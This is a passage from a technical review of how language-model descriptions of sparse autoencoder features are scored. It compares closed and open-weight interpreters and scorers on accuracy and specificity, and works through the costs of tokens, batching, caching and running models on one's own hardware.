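$$\text{clarity} = \left|\,2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\right|$$

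Here $a_c$ is the feature's activation on a passage written to fit the description, and $a_n$ is its activation on a random passage from a natural corpus. Clarity is 1 if the written passages always have the higher activation, and 0 if they have it half the time. The absolute value allows for neurons that represent something with negative activations.

Generation is good at catching labels that are too broad. A model asked to write passages with the word "stop" will produce "the bus stop" and "stop the car", which will not activate a feature that responds only to a narrower use of the word. Puri and colleagues found a feature that was labeled "belt" but responds to the expression "under someone's belt". Its clarity was low because passages about belts did not activate it. EleutherAI had a model write ten passages for each of 300 descriptions of GPT-2 features. For a significant fraction of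 the descriptions, none of the passages activated the feature, which may be partly due to the model that wrote them.

A narrow label scores well on this test. Every passage written for "'stop' after 'don't'" would activate the feature, and the result would not show that "won't stop" also activates it. Oikarinen and colleagues consider this an inherent limit of tests based on generated text, because model-written passages never cover the whole concept.

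Puri and colleagues' purity score has the opposite strength. A language model rates passages from a natural corpus for how clearly they express the description: 0 for not at all, 1 for partly, 2 for clearly. The researchers drop the passages rated 1 and sort the rest by the feature's activation, strongest first. Purity is the average precision of that ranking:

$$\text{purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

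The precision $p_j$ is the share of the first $j$ passages in the ranking that fit the description, and the recall $r_j$ is the share of all the fitting passages that are among those $j$. Suppose there are five passages, and the first, second and fourth fit. The precision at those three positions is 1, 1 and 3/4, and purity is their average, 0.92.

High purity means that the feature's strong activations are specific to the concept in the description, but the description may still be too broad for the feature. For "'stop' after 'don't'", about 40% of the strongly active passages would contain "won't stop" and get a rating of 0, so purity would be near 0.6. For "the word 'stop'", purity would be close to 1 unless the sample contained many other uses of the word. The "belt" label also had high purity. Using clarity and purity together would identify both bad labels for the "stop" feature, while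 using only one would miss one of them.

All these scores test a description against where a feature is active. Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring instead tests it against the subject model's output when a researcher strengthens the feature.

### How far do the scores agree with each other and with people?

Paulo and colleagues computed five of the scores for 800 descriptions of Gemma 2 9B features. They also asked people to rate 81 descriptions against 700 passages, at least five for each description. The ratings ran from 1 (unrelated to the text) to 4 (describes the activation of the tokens). The table shows rank correlations, which depend only on how two scores order the descriptions.

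| | Fuzzing | Simulation | Detection | Surprisal | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Fuzzing | – | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Simulation | | – | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Detection | | | – | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Surprisal | | | | – | 0.79 |

Simulation and fuzzing scores both depend on finding the right tokens, and they correlate well. Surprisal and embedding scores depend on the passage as a whole, and they correlate even more strongly with each other but hardly at all with simulation. Detection is closer to the passage-level scores, though it also correlates strongly with fuzzing.

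Two more of Paulo and colleagues' cases show why labels can score low on simulation. A label about web addresses with query parameters scores 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. A marked link is easy to recognise, but the label doesn't identify which part of the link activates the feature. A label about words for direction, movement or progression scores 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. Most of the active passages mention motion, but the simulator predicted activation on the wrong words.

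The human ratings support fuzzing, simulation and detection over the other two, but are too imprecise to rank those three. With 81 descriptions, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.60 is roughly 0.44 to 0.72. The rating scale has no penalty for a description that is too broad. For example, a person who reads "don't stop" beside the label "the word 'stop'" could reasonably give it a 4. Agreement with these ratings is therefore better evidence of coverage than of specificity.

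More recently, *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way of training SAEs, compared a stronger scorer, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with three people who repeated the describing and judging on 30 features of Gemma 2 2B. Their predictions matched the model's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74. Each person made 450 predictions, about 15 per feature, so one or two disagreements can change a feature's rank considerably. If the test is short, a scorer can be almost as good as a person at judging passages and still give an unreliable score for an individual feature.

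Puri and colleagues found that high simulation scores did not guarantee high purity. Among the descriptions that Choi and colleagues had generated for Llama 3.1 8B neurons, the top 10% by simulation score had only slightly better clarity than the rest, and their purity was worse. The interpreter that wrote them had been trained on descriptions with high simulation scores, and Puri and colleagues suspect that this taught it to neglect the feature's other activations.

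### The score also depends on the scorer

Paulo and colleagues gave the same descriptions to three scorers. The table shows the median scores.

| Scorer | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The two larger models are about equal on detection and fuzzing, where the answer is yes or no. Claude is better at simulation, which is harder. The small model is worse at all three. Moving from the 70B scorer to the 8B one lowers the detection score by 0.04, more than the 0.03 that an interpreter gains from seeing 40 examples instead of 10. If two papers use different scorers, a difference of that size between their interpreters may be due to the scorers rather than the descriptions.

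Errors by a weak scorer also cause some of the disagreement between scoring methods. On a subset of 100 features, when Claude replaced Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator, the correlation between simulation and fuzzing scores rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and that between simulation and detection scores rose from 0.31 to 0.38.

Scorers with similar overall ability can make different mistakes. Puri and colleagues compared several models' ratings of passages with those of GPT-4o, which they treated as the standard. When GPT-4o rated a passage as clearly expressing the description, the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B agreed 93% of the time and the closed GPT-4o mini 79%. When GPT-4o rated the description as absent, Llama agreed 89% of the time and GPT-4o mini 93%. Llama was thus the more generous rater. Both did badly on partial matches, agreeing with GPT-4o 32% and 45% of the time, respectively. The smallest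 model, Llama 3.2 1B, was unusable. Because the standard was itself a language model, these results don't show whether Llama 3.3 70B or GPT-4o mini was closer to a human reader.

These models are old by now, and newer scorers differ less in some tests. *C²R* reports correlations above 0.81 between scores from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini for every type of SAE it compares. Simulation still separates strong scorers from weak ones. Chen tested Jev and Llama 3.1 8B on the same descriptions of 49 GPT-2 features, with passages cut so that the active token's position gave no clue. Jev's average correlation was 0.33 and Llama's was 0.19. When Chen shuffled the descriptions so that each feature had another feature's label, both averages fell to about 0.02 or less. Both scorers were therefore using the descriptions, but Llama used them less well. A researcher who saw only Llama's score might have wrongly attributed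 it to poor descriptions from the interpreter.

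## Do closed models write better descriptions than open-weight ones?

A fair comparison changes only the interpreter. Both interpreters should describe the same features from the same examples with the same prompt, and one scorer should grade both sets of descriptions on the same passages. Any of these factors can affect the scores more than the choice of interpreter does. Different examples changed the food feature's detection score by 0.35, and a smaller scorer lowered the median score by 0.04.

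In an appendix to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, two open-weight models, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral, each wrote descriptions for the other to score. In one of the conditions tested, the AUC on 100 random GPT-2 features was 0.75 when Qwen wrote the descriptions and 0.71 when Mistral did. On the 100 features whose removal did the most damage to GPT-2, it was 0.47 with Qwen writing and 0.67 with Mistral. Because changing the writer also changed the scorer, we can't tell from these figures which change reversed the order.

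A fixed scorer may still be biased. Kim and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B both to write descriptions and to score them, and warn that a model may be biased toward its own output. They expect the bias to be small when the scorer only classifies passages and doesn't judge the quality of a description. Still, in both main comparisons of closed and open-weight interpreters, the scorer came from the same model family as one of the interpreters.

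### From "somewhat worse" to near parity

In July 2024, EleutherAI compared interpreters on a GPT-2 SAE with about 132,000 features. The models described 350 features and one researcher described 35. EleutherAI concluded that open models wrote and scored descriptions reasonably well, but somewhat worse than closed models like Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Paulo and colleagues, from the same group, later repeated the comparison with the newer Llama 3.1 and found almost no gap. The table gives their median scores.

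| Interpreter | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Random description | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

The test set had just over 500 features, and the middle half of Claude's detection scores ran from 0.65 to 0.85. With that sample size and spread, the median has a standard error of about 0.01. The differences between Claude and the larger Llama on fuzzing and detection are therefore no bigger than chance would produce. The smaller Llama's deficit of 0.04 to 0.06 is too large to be explained by chance.

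The two studies used different versions of Llama, but they also differed in the subject model, the SAE, the number of features and the mix of test passages, so the later result doesn't show that Llama had improved or that open models had caught up.

### How much could the test reveal?

Paulo and colleagues developed their prompt on Llama, and they say Claude's descriptions might have been better with a prompt written for Claude. Llama may have been at a disadvantage too, because they ran it in 4-bit form. This stores each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16 so that the model fits on fewer chips, but it usually reduces quality somewhat. They did not measure either effect.

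A bigger problem is that the inactive passages were random, so a broad label scored almost as well as a specific one. The models' similar scores are therefore good evidence that both identify the right general kind of text, but poor evidence of how specific their labels are.

On fuzzing and detection, the human interpreter scored no higher than Claude or the larger Llama. All three scored within 0.01 of each other and far below a perfect score. Because such different interpreters scored so similarly, the limit probably lies in the features or the scorer.

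Simulation did separate the human from the models, with scores of 0.36 for the human, 0.30 for Claude and 0.29 for the larger Llama. The human's lead is about twice the gap between the two Llamas. Better descriptions than either model's were evidently possible, but the size of the lead is less certain because the simulation scores cover only 100 features. The reported spread is also oddly narrow, with the middle half of Claude's scores between 0.28 and 0.32, although individual features that Paulo and colleagues discuss score from 0.04 to 0.73.

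The embedding scores are weak evidence that Claude's descriptions were more specific than Llama's. Claude and the human both scored higher than Llama, Claude by 0.03. Narrow descriptions written from only the strongest examples also scored well, at 0.70 against 0.66 for those written from random samples. Claude's lead may come from similarly narrow wording, but embedding is one of the scores that agree least with human ratings.

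### Size, model generation and openness

Closed models are often larger and newer than the open-weight models researchers compare them with, so a closed model can write better descriptions for reasons unrelated to being closed. Within the Llama family, going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the scores by 0.03 to 0.06. Switching from the 70-billion-parameter Llama to Claude did not measurably raise the fuzzing and detection scores.

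In 2023, Bills and colleagues compared interpreters of different sizes, and GPT-4 scored highest. All the interpreters were OpenAI's own models, so the difference in scores was not due to whether a model was closed or open-weight.

Puri and colleagues ran the most useful comparison for specificity. They took 1,000 random SAE features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, gave several interpreters each feature's strongest examples, and scored every description with GPT-4o mini. Besides clarity and purity, they report *responsiveness*, which uses the same formula as clarity but compares natural passages that fit the description with those that don't.

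| Interpreter | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (4-bit) | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The smallest Llama often failed to follow the required format. Above that size, responsiveness and purity rise steadily, and the 70B Llama equals GPT-4o mini on both. But clarity, the measure that catches broad labels, stays between 0.50 and 0.54 for the Llamas from 3B to 70B, and both GPT models score higher. A clarity of 0.54 means that a passage written from the description activates the feature more than a random passage does in roughly 77% of comparisons, compared with about 80% for GPT-4o.

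GPT-4o's lead of 0.07 over the 70B Llama is very probably real, and GPT-4o mini's lead of 0.04 is borderline, if clarity varies between features about as much here as it does in *Semantic Regexes* (2025). *Semantic Regexes*, which tests a structured notation for descriptions, reports a standard deviation of 0.37 across 520 GPT-2 features. With a similar spread, the difference between two averages over 1,000 features has a standard error of about 0.02 at most.

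Even if GPT-4o's lead is real, its descriptions may be more precise, or GPT-4o mini, which wrote the test passages, may work better with descriptions phrased the way GPT models phrase them. There is some reason to suspect the second explanation, because the GPT models did best with a GPT scorer, while Llama tied with Claude when Llama was the scorer. Rescoring the same descriptions with a model from a third family would help separate the two explanations.

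Whatever its cause, the gap between GPT-4o and the 70B Llama is modest, no larger than the gain from adding five worked examples to the prompt. Puri and colleagues' whole pipeline scored 0.57 on this SAE, while Neuronpedia's descriptions scored 0.43, so the difference between the two pipelines was twice the gap between the two models.

A weaker interpreter may also be good enough for comparing description methods, even if people who want to use the descriptions need the best one. When *Semantic Regexes* replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o as both interpreter and scorer, the ranking of the three kinds of description it compares stayed the same.

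The clearest evidence on how a model's generation affects its descriptions comes from images. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) studied SAE features from vision models in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They cut each picture into a grid of 16 patches and had another model caption every patch. A Gemma model then read the captions with their activations, described the feature, and used that description to predict the feature's activations on new pictures. The table gives the average correlation for 100 features of one SAE trained on bird photographs.

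| Parameters | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | – | 0.20 |
| 4 billion | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 12 billion | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 26 billion | – | 0.33 |

The Gemma 4 model with 4 billion parameters did as well as the Gemma 3 model with 12 billion, and models larger than 12 billion did no better. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, the correlation fell to about zero, so the models were using the captions. But each Gemma model both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, so some of the improvement may come from better predictions rather than better descriptions. The captions may also have limited the results, since a better interpreter can't recover what a caption left out.

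Chiaburu and colleagues list results from GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 for reference, at about 0.15 for text features and above 0.6 for protein features. These results come from other studies of different features, so they don't show whether Gemma is better or worse than either model.

Their survey of 16 people contrasts with the human lead in simulation. On two features, Gemma's correlations were 0.66 and 0.88, while the people averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Most of the people recognised the same concepts as Gemma, branches and water, but they had more trouble predicting the activations than finding the description.

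### One feature, several descriptions

Average scores don't show how the descriptions differ. A stronger model might write narrower descriptions, write longer ones that are otherwise no different, or add details unrelated to the feature.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scored Neuronpedia's descriptions by three closed models: GPT-4o mini, which writes the site's default labels, and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. One of its measures is a generation test, with GPT-5.4-mini as the evaluator. The table gives the success rate in percent for two layers of each subject model.

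| Subject model | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, earlier table layer | 21.0 | 40.0 | 38.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, later table layer | 27.8 | 49.4 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, earlier table layer | 33.9 | 55.7 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, later table layer | 27.9 | 49.7 | 46.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B, earlier table layer | 37.6 | 44.4 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, later table layer | 16.2 | 18.8 | 18.6 |

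On the two smaller subject models, the stronger interpreters raised the success rate by 18 to 22 percentage points. On Gemma 2 27B they raised it only slightly, and in one layer GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o mini. Claude had the highest success rate in every row even though the evaluator was an OpenAI model, which is evidence against scorers strongly favouring models from their own family. On a second measure of how well a description captures the activating text, GPT-5 usually scored higher than Claude, so the two are about equal overall.

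These descriptions came ready-made from Neuronpedia, so differences in the prompts or examples may account for part of the gain. All three interpreters are closed, so the table shows how much a more capable model can help, and an open-weight model of similar ability might do as well. He and colleagues trained open-weight models of 8 to 27 billion parameters specifically for this task, and those models beat all three closed ones on this test in every layer.

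On 2,000 features of Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues also tested whether different features get different descriptions. They compared the similarity of the features' decoder directions with the similarity of their descriptions. The collision rate, which is high when unlike features have similar descriptions, was 15.9% for GPT-4o mini and 6.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For one feature of Gemma 2 9B, GPT-4o mini wrote the broad label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", while the specially trained interpreter named the Dart programming language and its core library. A sentence about HTML buttons, written from the first label, did not activate the feature. A sentence about Dart, written from the second, produced an activation of 136, above the highest value Neuronpedia had on record (81).

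GPT-4o mini also tended to describe a word's meaning instead of naming the word. It labelled one feature of Llama 3.1 8B "Phrases indicating possession or ownership", while the trained interpreter wrote that the feature responds to the verb "has". The difference matters for a phrase like "has been", which contains the word but doesn't express ownership.

GPT-5 is far more capable than the models that made the "stop" mistake in 2023, but it made the same kind of mistake with another Llama feature. It described the feature as third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in "-s", yet a sentence in which an analyst "checks" figures and "signs" a report gave an activation of zero. According to the trained interpreter, the feature responds to film titles that include the word "Hates", and a sentence with three invented titles of that kind activated it strongly. GPT-5's label fits "hates", but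 it also fits thousands of other verbs.

The winning label also says that the titles have provocative or humorous themes, but the test sentence can't confirm this because its titles were absurd too. Testing a serious title containing "Hates", or the same word outside a title, would show which parts of the label are needed. He and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the strengths of their method, so the cases show what kinds of mistake occur but not how often.

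On average, the stronger closed models seem to write narrower descriptions than GPT-4o mini, and most of the added detail correctly describes the text that activates the feature. It is harder to tell whether they also invent details, because an unnecessary restriction doesn't lower a label's generation score and makes the label less likely to resemble another feature's. Both of He and colleagues' measures could therefore reward a detail that isn't true of the feature.

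Paulo and colleagues point out that the usual scores also don't penalise length. Using a recent closed model doesn't guarantee a short label. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, wrote the 89-word description that Parkhamchuk and Payne rejected.

### What is known about current models

No controlled study compares the strongest current closed models with the strongest current open-weight ones. He et al. compare recent closed interpreters with one another, and Chiaburu et al. compare recent open-weight ones. The three interpreters in Kim et al. didn't work from the same inputs, and all are now old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B were nearly equal, but that result covers only those two models, both from 2024.

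The closest evidence comes from the reverse task, where a model starts with a concept and looks for the feature that represents it. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents 20 such tasks on an SAE with 131,072 features per layer, trained on Gemma 2 9B. Given the concept "Portuguese", for example, an agent writes test sentences, sees which features they activate, revises the sentences, and then submits one feature.

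One part of the grading, which is close to a test of specificity, measures how well the chosen feature separates passages that express the concept from neutral passages and from passages easily confused with it, such as English text about Portuguese. A score of 100 means perfect separation, and 0 means chance. The overall score averages this with the feature's prominence and its effect in steering.

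| Agent | Separation | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Reference feature chosen by experts | 98.9 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.9 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.0 | 65.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 84.9 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.4 | 50.3 |

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 come from Chinese labs that publish their models' weights. Kimi's lead over Claude Opus 5 is smaller than the variation between Kimi's own runs, so the two are effectively tied. GLM-5.2 ranks near the bottom, and GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model, ranks last. The comparison is not fully like for like, because Luna ran in different agent software from the other four.

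An agent that is good at finding a feature might still describe one badly. Tan and colleagues report that agents often designed sensible contrasts and then misread the measurements. An interpreter that only reads examples has no measurements to misread. But both tasks depend on noticing where a concept stops applying, and in their study, whether a model was open or closed did not predict success. General ability was a better predictor, as the agents' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with an independent index of model capability.

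## What does each kind of interpreter cost?

Companies that host language models charge by the token, with one price for the text a customer sends and a higher one for the text the model writes. The cost of describing $N$ features is therefore

$$C = N\,(t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})$$

where $t_{\text{in}}$ and $t_{\text{out}}$ are the input and output tokens per feature, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token.

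In July 2024 EleutherAI measured an average of 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens per description. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to *Claude API Pricing Reference* (2026), an unofficial list. At those prices, describing a million features costs 963 × $3 + 30 × $15 = $3,339, close to EleutherAI's estimate of $3,400.

OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-4o mini at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, so the same job costs $162, close to EleutherAI's figure of $160. A researcher in 2024 could cut the bill by a factor of 20 by choosing a smaller closed model over a larger one.

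### Prices in late 2026

The table repeats the calculation with recent prices, in dollars per million tokens.

| Interpreter | Type | Input | Output | One million descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | leading closed | 8.00 | 40.00 | $8,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | mid-range closed | 2.00 | 10.00 | $2,230 |
| GPT-6 Luna | small closed | 0.10 | 0.50 | $111 |
| gpt-oss-20b | small open-weight | 0.08 | 0.35 | $88 |

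The prices for Astra and Luna come from OpenAI's standard price list, and the price for Sonnet comes from Anthropic's *Pricing*. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading general model, costs the same as Astra, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). Open-weight models have no single official price because any company can host them and set its own. The prices for gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, come from an anonymous list, *AI API Pricing October 2026* (2026), and are less certain than the others.

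A model's size affects its price far more than whether its weights are open. Astra costs 80 times as much as Luna, which costs only about a quarter more than gpt-oss-20b. A larger open-weight model costs more than a small closed one. A million descriptions from Llama 70B cost $339, three times Luna's price, at the roughly $0.34 and $0.39 that Paulo and colleagues' cost estimates imply.

These prices will change. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, then its cheapest current model, by about 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. A million descriptions would have cost about $1,140 before the cut and $229 after it, and would now cost half that with GPT-6 Luna.

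The calculation also assumes that the interpreter writes only the description. Many current models first write out a chain of reasoning, which the customer also pays for. The reasoning-effort settings in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* run from low to max, with no way to turn reasoning off, and TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes that model's thinking as always on. Anthropic charges for thinking at the output price, as eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026) notes. At $40 per million output tokens, every 100 tokens of thinking per feature add $4,000 to the bill for a million features, so about 220 tokens, a paragraph or two, would double it.

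The number of input tokens also varies, because models split the same text differently and a prompt with 40 long passages can be several times the length of EleutherAI's. Pipelines that do more work per feature cost more. Choi and colleagues' pipeline, for example, costs $0.046 per neuron. Interpreters that read the feature's own vector don't need tokens for examples.

### Scoring usually costs more than writing

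Scoring descriptions can cost more than writing them if each feature is tested on many passages. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writing descriptions for a million features would cost $3,400 and scoring them by either detection or fuzzing would cost $2,540. The scoring estimate assumes one prompt per feature, containing five test passages. Testing each feature on 100 passages would take 20 such prompts and cost about $51,000 per million features.

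Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each.

| Test | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

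Claude's price for all-at-once simulation is hypothetical, because outsiders could not get the token probabilities that the method needs. The available choice was between $3,600 with Llama and $219,100 with Claude using a slower method, which is about 61 times as much. Claude's token prices are 9 times higher, and the slower method multiplies the cost by about another 7. This is the largest cost advantage of open weights in any of these figures, and much of it comes from access to the model's probabilities. Embedding scoring needs only a small model and costs about $50.

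Paulo and colleagues also estimate that writing a million descriptions with their standard set-up would cost $200, or $20 per 100,000. This can't be compared directly with the table's fuzzing cost, which is 34 times as high, because the two estimates can't have used the same token price. Forty passages of 32 tokens come to 1,280 tokens before any instructions, so $200 for a million features implies a price of at most $0.16 per million input tokens. The table's Llama column implies about $0.34.

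At the price implied by the table, the passages and a 30-token answer alone would cost about $45 per 100,000 features with Llama. The true figure is higher because the prompt also contains instructions, solved cases and activation strengths. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* gives a rough upper limit. Its 40-example prompts to GPT-4.1 cost $5 for 540 features, or about 4,500 input tokens each at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. Some of its text is in languages that take more tokens than English. At that prompt length, Llama would cost about $154 per 100,000 features. Detection and fuzzing together cost $1,264 for the same number of features, so scoring costs 8 to 28 times as much as writing the labels. Paulo and colleagues' main comparisons used 200 passages per feature, which would double the scoring cost.

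*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* reports spending $5 on the descriptions and $45 on detection and fuzzing with 100 passages each. If GPT-4.1 also did the scoring, the estimate from Paulo and colleagues' token counts is $42, close to the actual cost.

The scorer is therefore the first place to save money. At the late-2026 prices, describing 100,000 features with Astra costs $890. Running detection and fuzzing costs another $31,200 with Astra, but only $390 with Luna. A cheap scorer makes more mistakes, especially in simulation, so a researcher should first compare it with a stronger one on a few hundred features. Researchers who only need the average quality of a set of labels can score a random sample.

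### Batches and caches

Feature descriptions aren't needed immediately, so they suit *batch processing*, in which the customer submits a large set of requests and the service runs them at a lower price when it has spare capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge half price for batches, which reduces the cost of the million descriptions from Astra to $4,450. OpenAI also discounts eligible background requests by 30% for a two-hour window and 40% for an eight-hour window.

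*Prompt caching* saves money when many prompts begin with the same text, such as instructions and solved cases. The service stores its processed version of that text and charges less to reuse it. Astra's cached input costs $0.40 per million tokens instead of $8. Anthropic usually charges a tenth of the input price for reuse, and less on some of its larger models. Storing the text costs more than ordinary input (1.25 times as much for five minutes at Anthropic), but the customer recovers the extra cost after one reuse.

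Caching saves a larger share of the cost of scoring descriptions than of writing them. In EleutherAI's prompts for writing descriptions, 397 of the 963 input tokens were the same every time, and the rest were the feature's own passages. Reusing the shared part would cut the cost of writing descriptions with Astra by about a third. In Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing test, 14,200 of the 19,600 input tokens are reusable. If every prompt used the cache, fuzzing 100,000 features with Astra would cost about $5,900 instead of $16,700, and about $2,900 with the batch discount as well.

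Those savings are a best case, because the 14,200 tokens are an opening of about 710 tokens repeated 20 times, and some services cache only longer openings. It's worth running a few hundred requests and checking the bill before starting on a million.

### Renting the model or running it

Researchers can avoid token charges by running an open-weight model on their own GPUs. EleutherAI ran a compressed version of Llama 3 70B on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of memory. One description took 3.14 seconds, so a million would take about 36 days. A fuzzing or detection prompt with five passages took 4.29 seconds. Running both tests on 100,000 features, with 100 passages per feature in each test, would take about 200 days.

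Whether this saves money depends on what it replaces. Suppose the computer costs $5,000 and uses half a kilowatt, at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. Electricity for a million descriptions comes to about $65. The computer pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{\text{price of the computer}}{\text{service charge per feature} - \text{electricity per feature}}$$

| Alternative | Charge per million descriptions | Break-even volume | Running time |
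|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B from a hosting service | $339 | 18 million | 22 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra at the batch price | $4,450 | 1.1 million | 6 weeks |
| GPT-6.2 Astra at the standard price | $8,900 | 570,000 | 3 weeks |

Buying a computer pays off within one large SAE project for a group that would otherwise use a leading closed model, as long as Llama's descriptions are good enough. If the group would otherwise rent the same open-weight model, the purchase pays off only after 18 million descriptions, more than three times the number of features in Qwen-Scope's SAEs for Qwen3.5-27B.

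EleutherAI's speed dates from 2024, and newer chips or software that handles many prompts at once can be much faster. If the computer were ten times as fast, the break-even volume against hosted Llama would fall only from 18 million to 15 million, because most of the cost is the price of the computer, but the computer would reach that volume in about eight weeks. Speed matters more for a rented GPU. Renting one to write descriptions is cheaper than hosted Llama only below $0.39 an hour at EleutherAI's speed, or below $3.90 an hour at ten times that speed.

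Many interpretability groups already own GPUs to run the subject model and record its activations. Running an open-weight interpreter on those GPUs during idle hours costs little more than the electricity, so it saves these groups money over a closed interpreter from the first feature they label.

### Costs that are not in the token price

The provider of a closed model can withdraw it. Anthropic lists Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 as retired everywhere except on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. OpenAI's November 2026 price list marks the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 as deprecated, meaning that OpenAI plans to withdraw it. A 2025 paper used that version to describe the 540 language features. Once it is gone, nobody can rerun those descriptions or add new ones from the same interpreter for comparison. According to TrustList, Anthropic will keep the newer Claude Fable 5.2 until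 at least 9 November 2027, one year after its release.

The model behind a name can also change. OpenAI offers names such as "gpt-daybreak-blue-latest", which currently points to GPT-5.6 Sol and will point to newer models later. A researcher who used that name in September and December could get descriptions from two different models without noticing. Using a dated version avoids this until OpenAI withdraws that version.

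Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep the same file indefinitely. Exact replication still requires a record of the version, the prompt, the settings and any compression of the weights. If the model is rented instead, the hosting company may compress it differently or stop offering it, but another company can host the same weights.

Users who have an interpreter's weights can also train it further. OpenAI no longer accepts new users for its fine-tuning service, which trains its models on a customer's data. In tests by He and colleagues, the specially trained interpreters that beat GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were all open-weight.

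With any hosted model, open-weight or closed, the activating examples leave the researcher's computers. This hardly matters when they come from a public corpus, but it matters a great deal when they come from medical records, customer conversations or a company's unreleased model. OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days to check for abuse, and customers need its approval to have nothing stored, according to *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an independent profile of the model. Both OpenAI and Anthropic charge 10% more to process data in a chosen region, but the data still goes to the company. Keeping it in-house requires running a model on the researcher's own hardware.

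The skill and time needed to run a model can easily cost more than the tokens. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight but only 35 GB at 4 bits, which fits on a 48 GB card. A trillion-parameter model needs 500 GB even at 4 bits, or at least eleven such cards. The choice of software also affects running time. EleutherAI's simulation test took 74 seconds for five passages, partly because the tool that forced the model's answers into a valid format was slow.

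Some researchers still find descriptions too expensive. Swift and Psounis (2026) call the cost of generating them "a notable accessibility barrier". In *Follow the Features*, they used SAE features of Gemma 3 12B to choose training data for other models, and looked up the four most important features on Neuronpedia. One had no description, and two had descriptions but no activating examples to check them against. The fourth was labelled "numbers after quotes", but its examples showed spaces before numbers and the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's". To save money elsewhere, they ran an open-weight Qwen model on their own two A6000 cards to judge the trained models' answers.

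Token prices can explain only a small part of that barrier. With EleutherAI's prompt, it would cost less than four cents to describe the four features with Astra. Describing all 65,536 features of the SAE would cost about $580 with Astra and about $7 with Luna. But three of the four features had no activating examples on Neuronpedia, so someone would first have to collect examples by running Gemma 3 12B and its SAE over a large body of text, which costs the same whichever interpreter is used.

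## Can sampling, training or experiments improve the descriptions?

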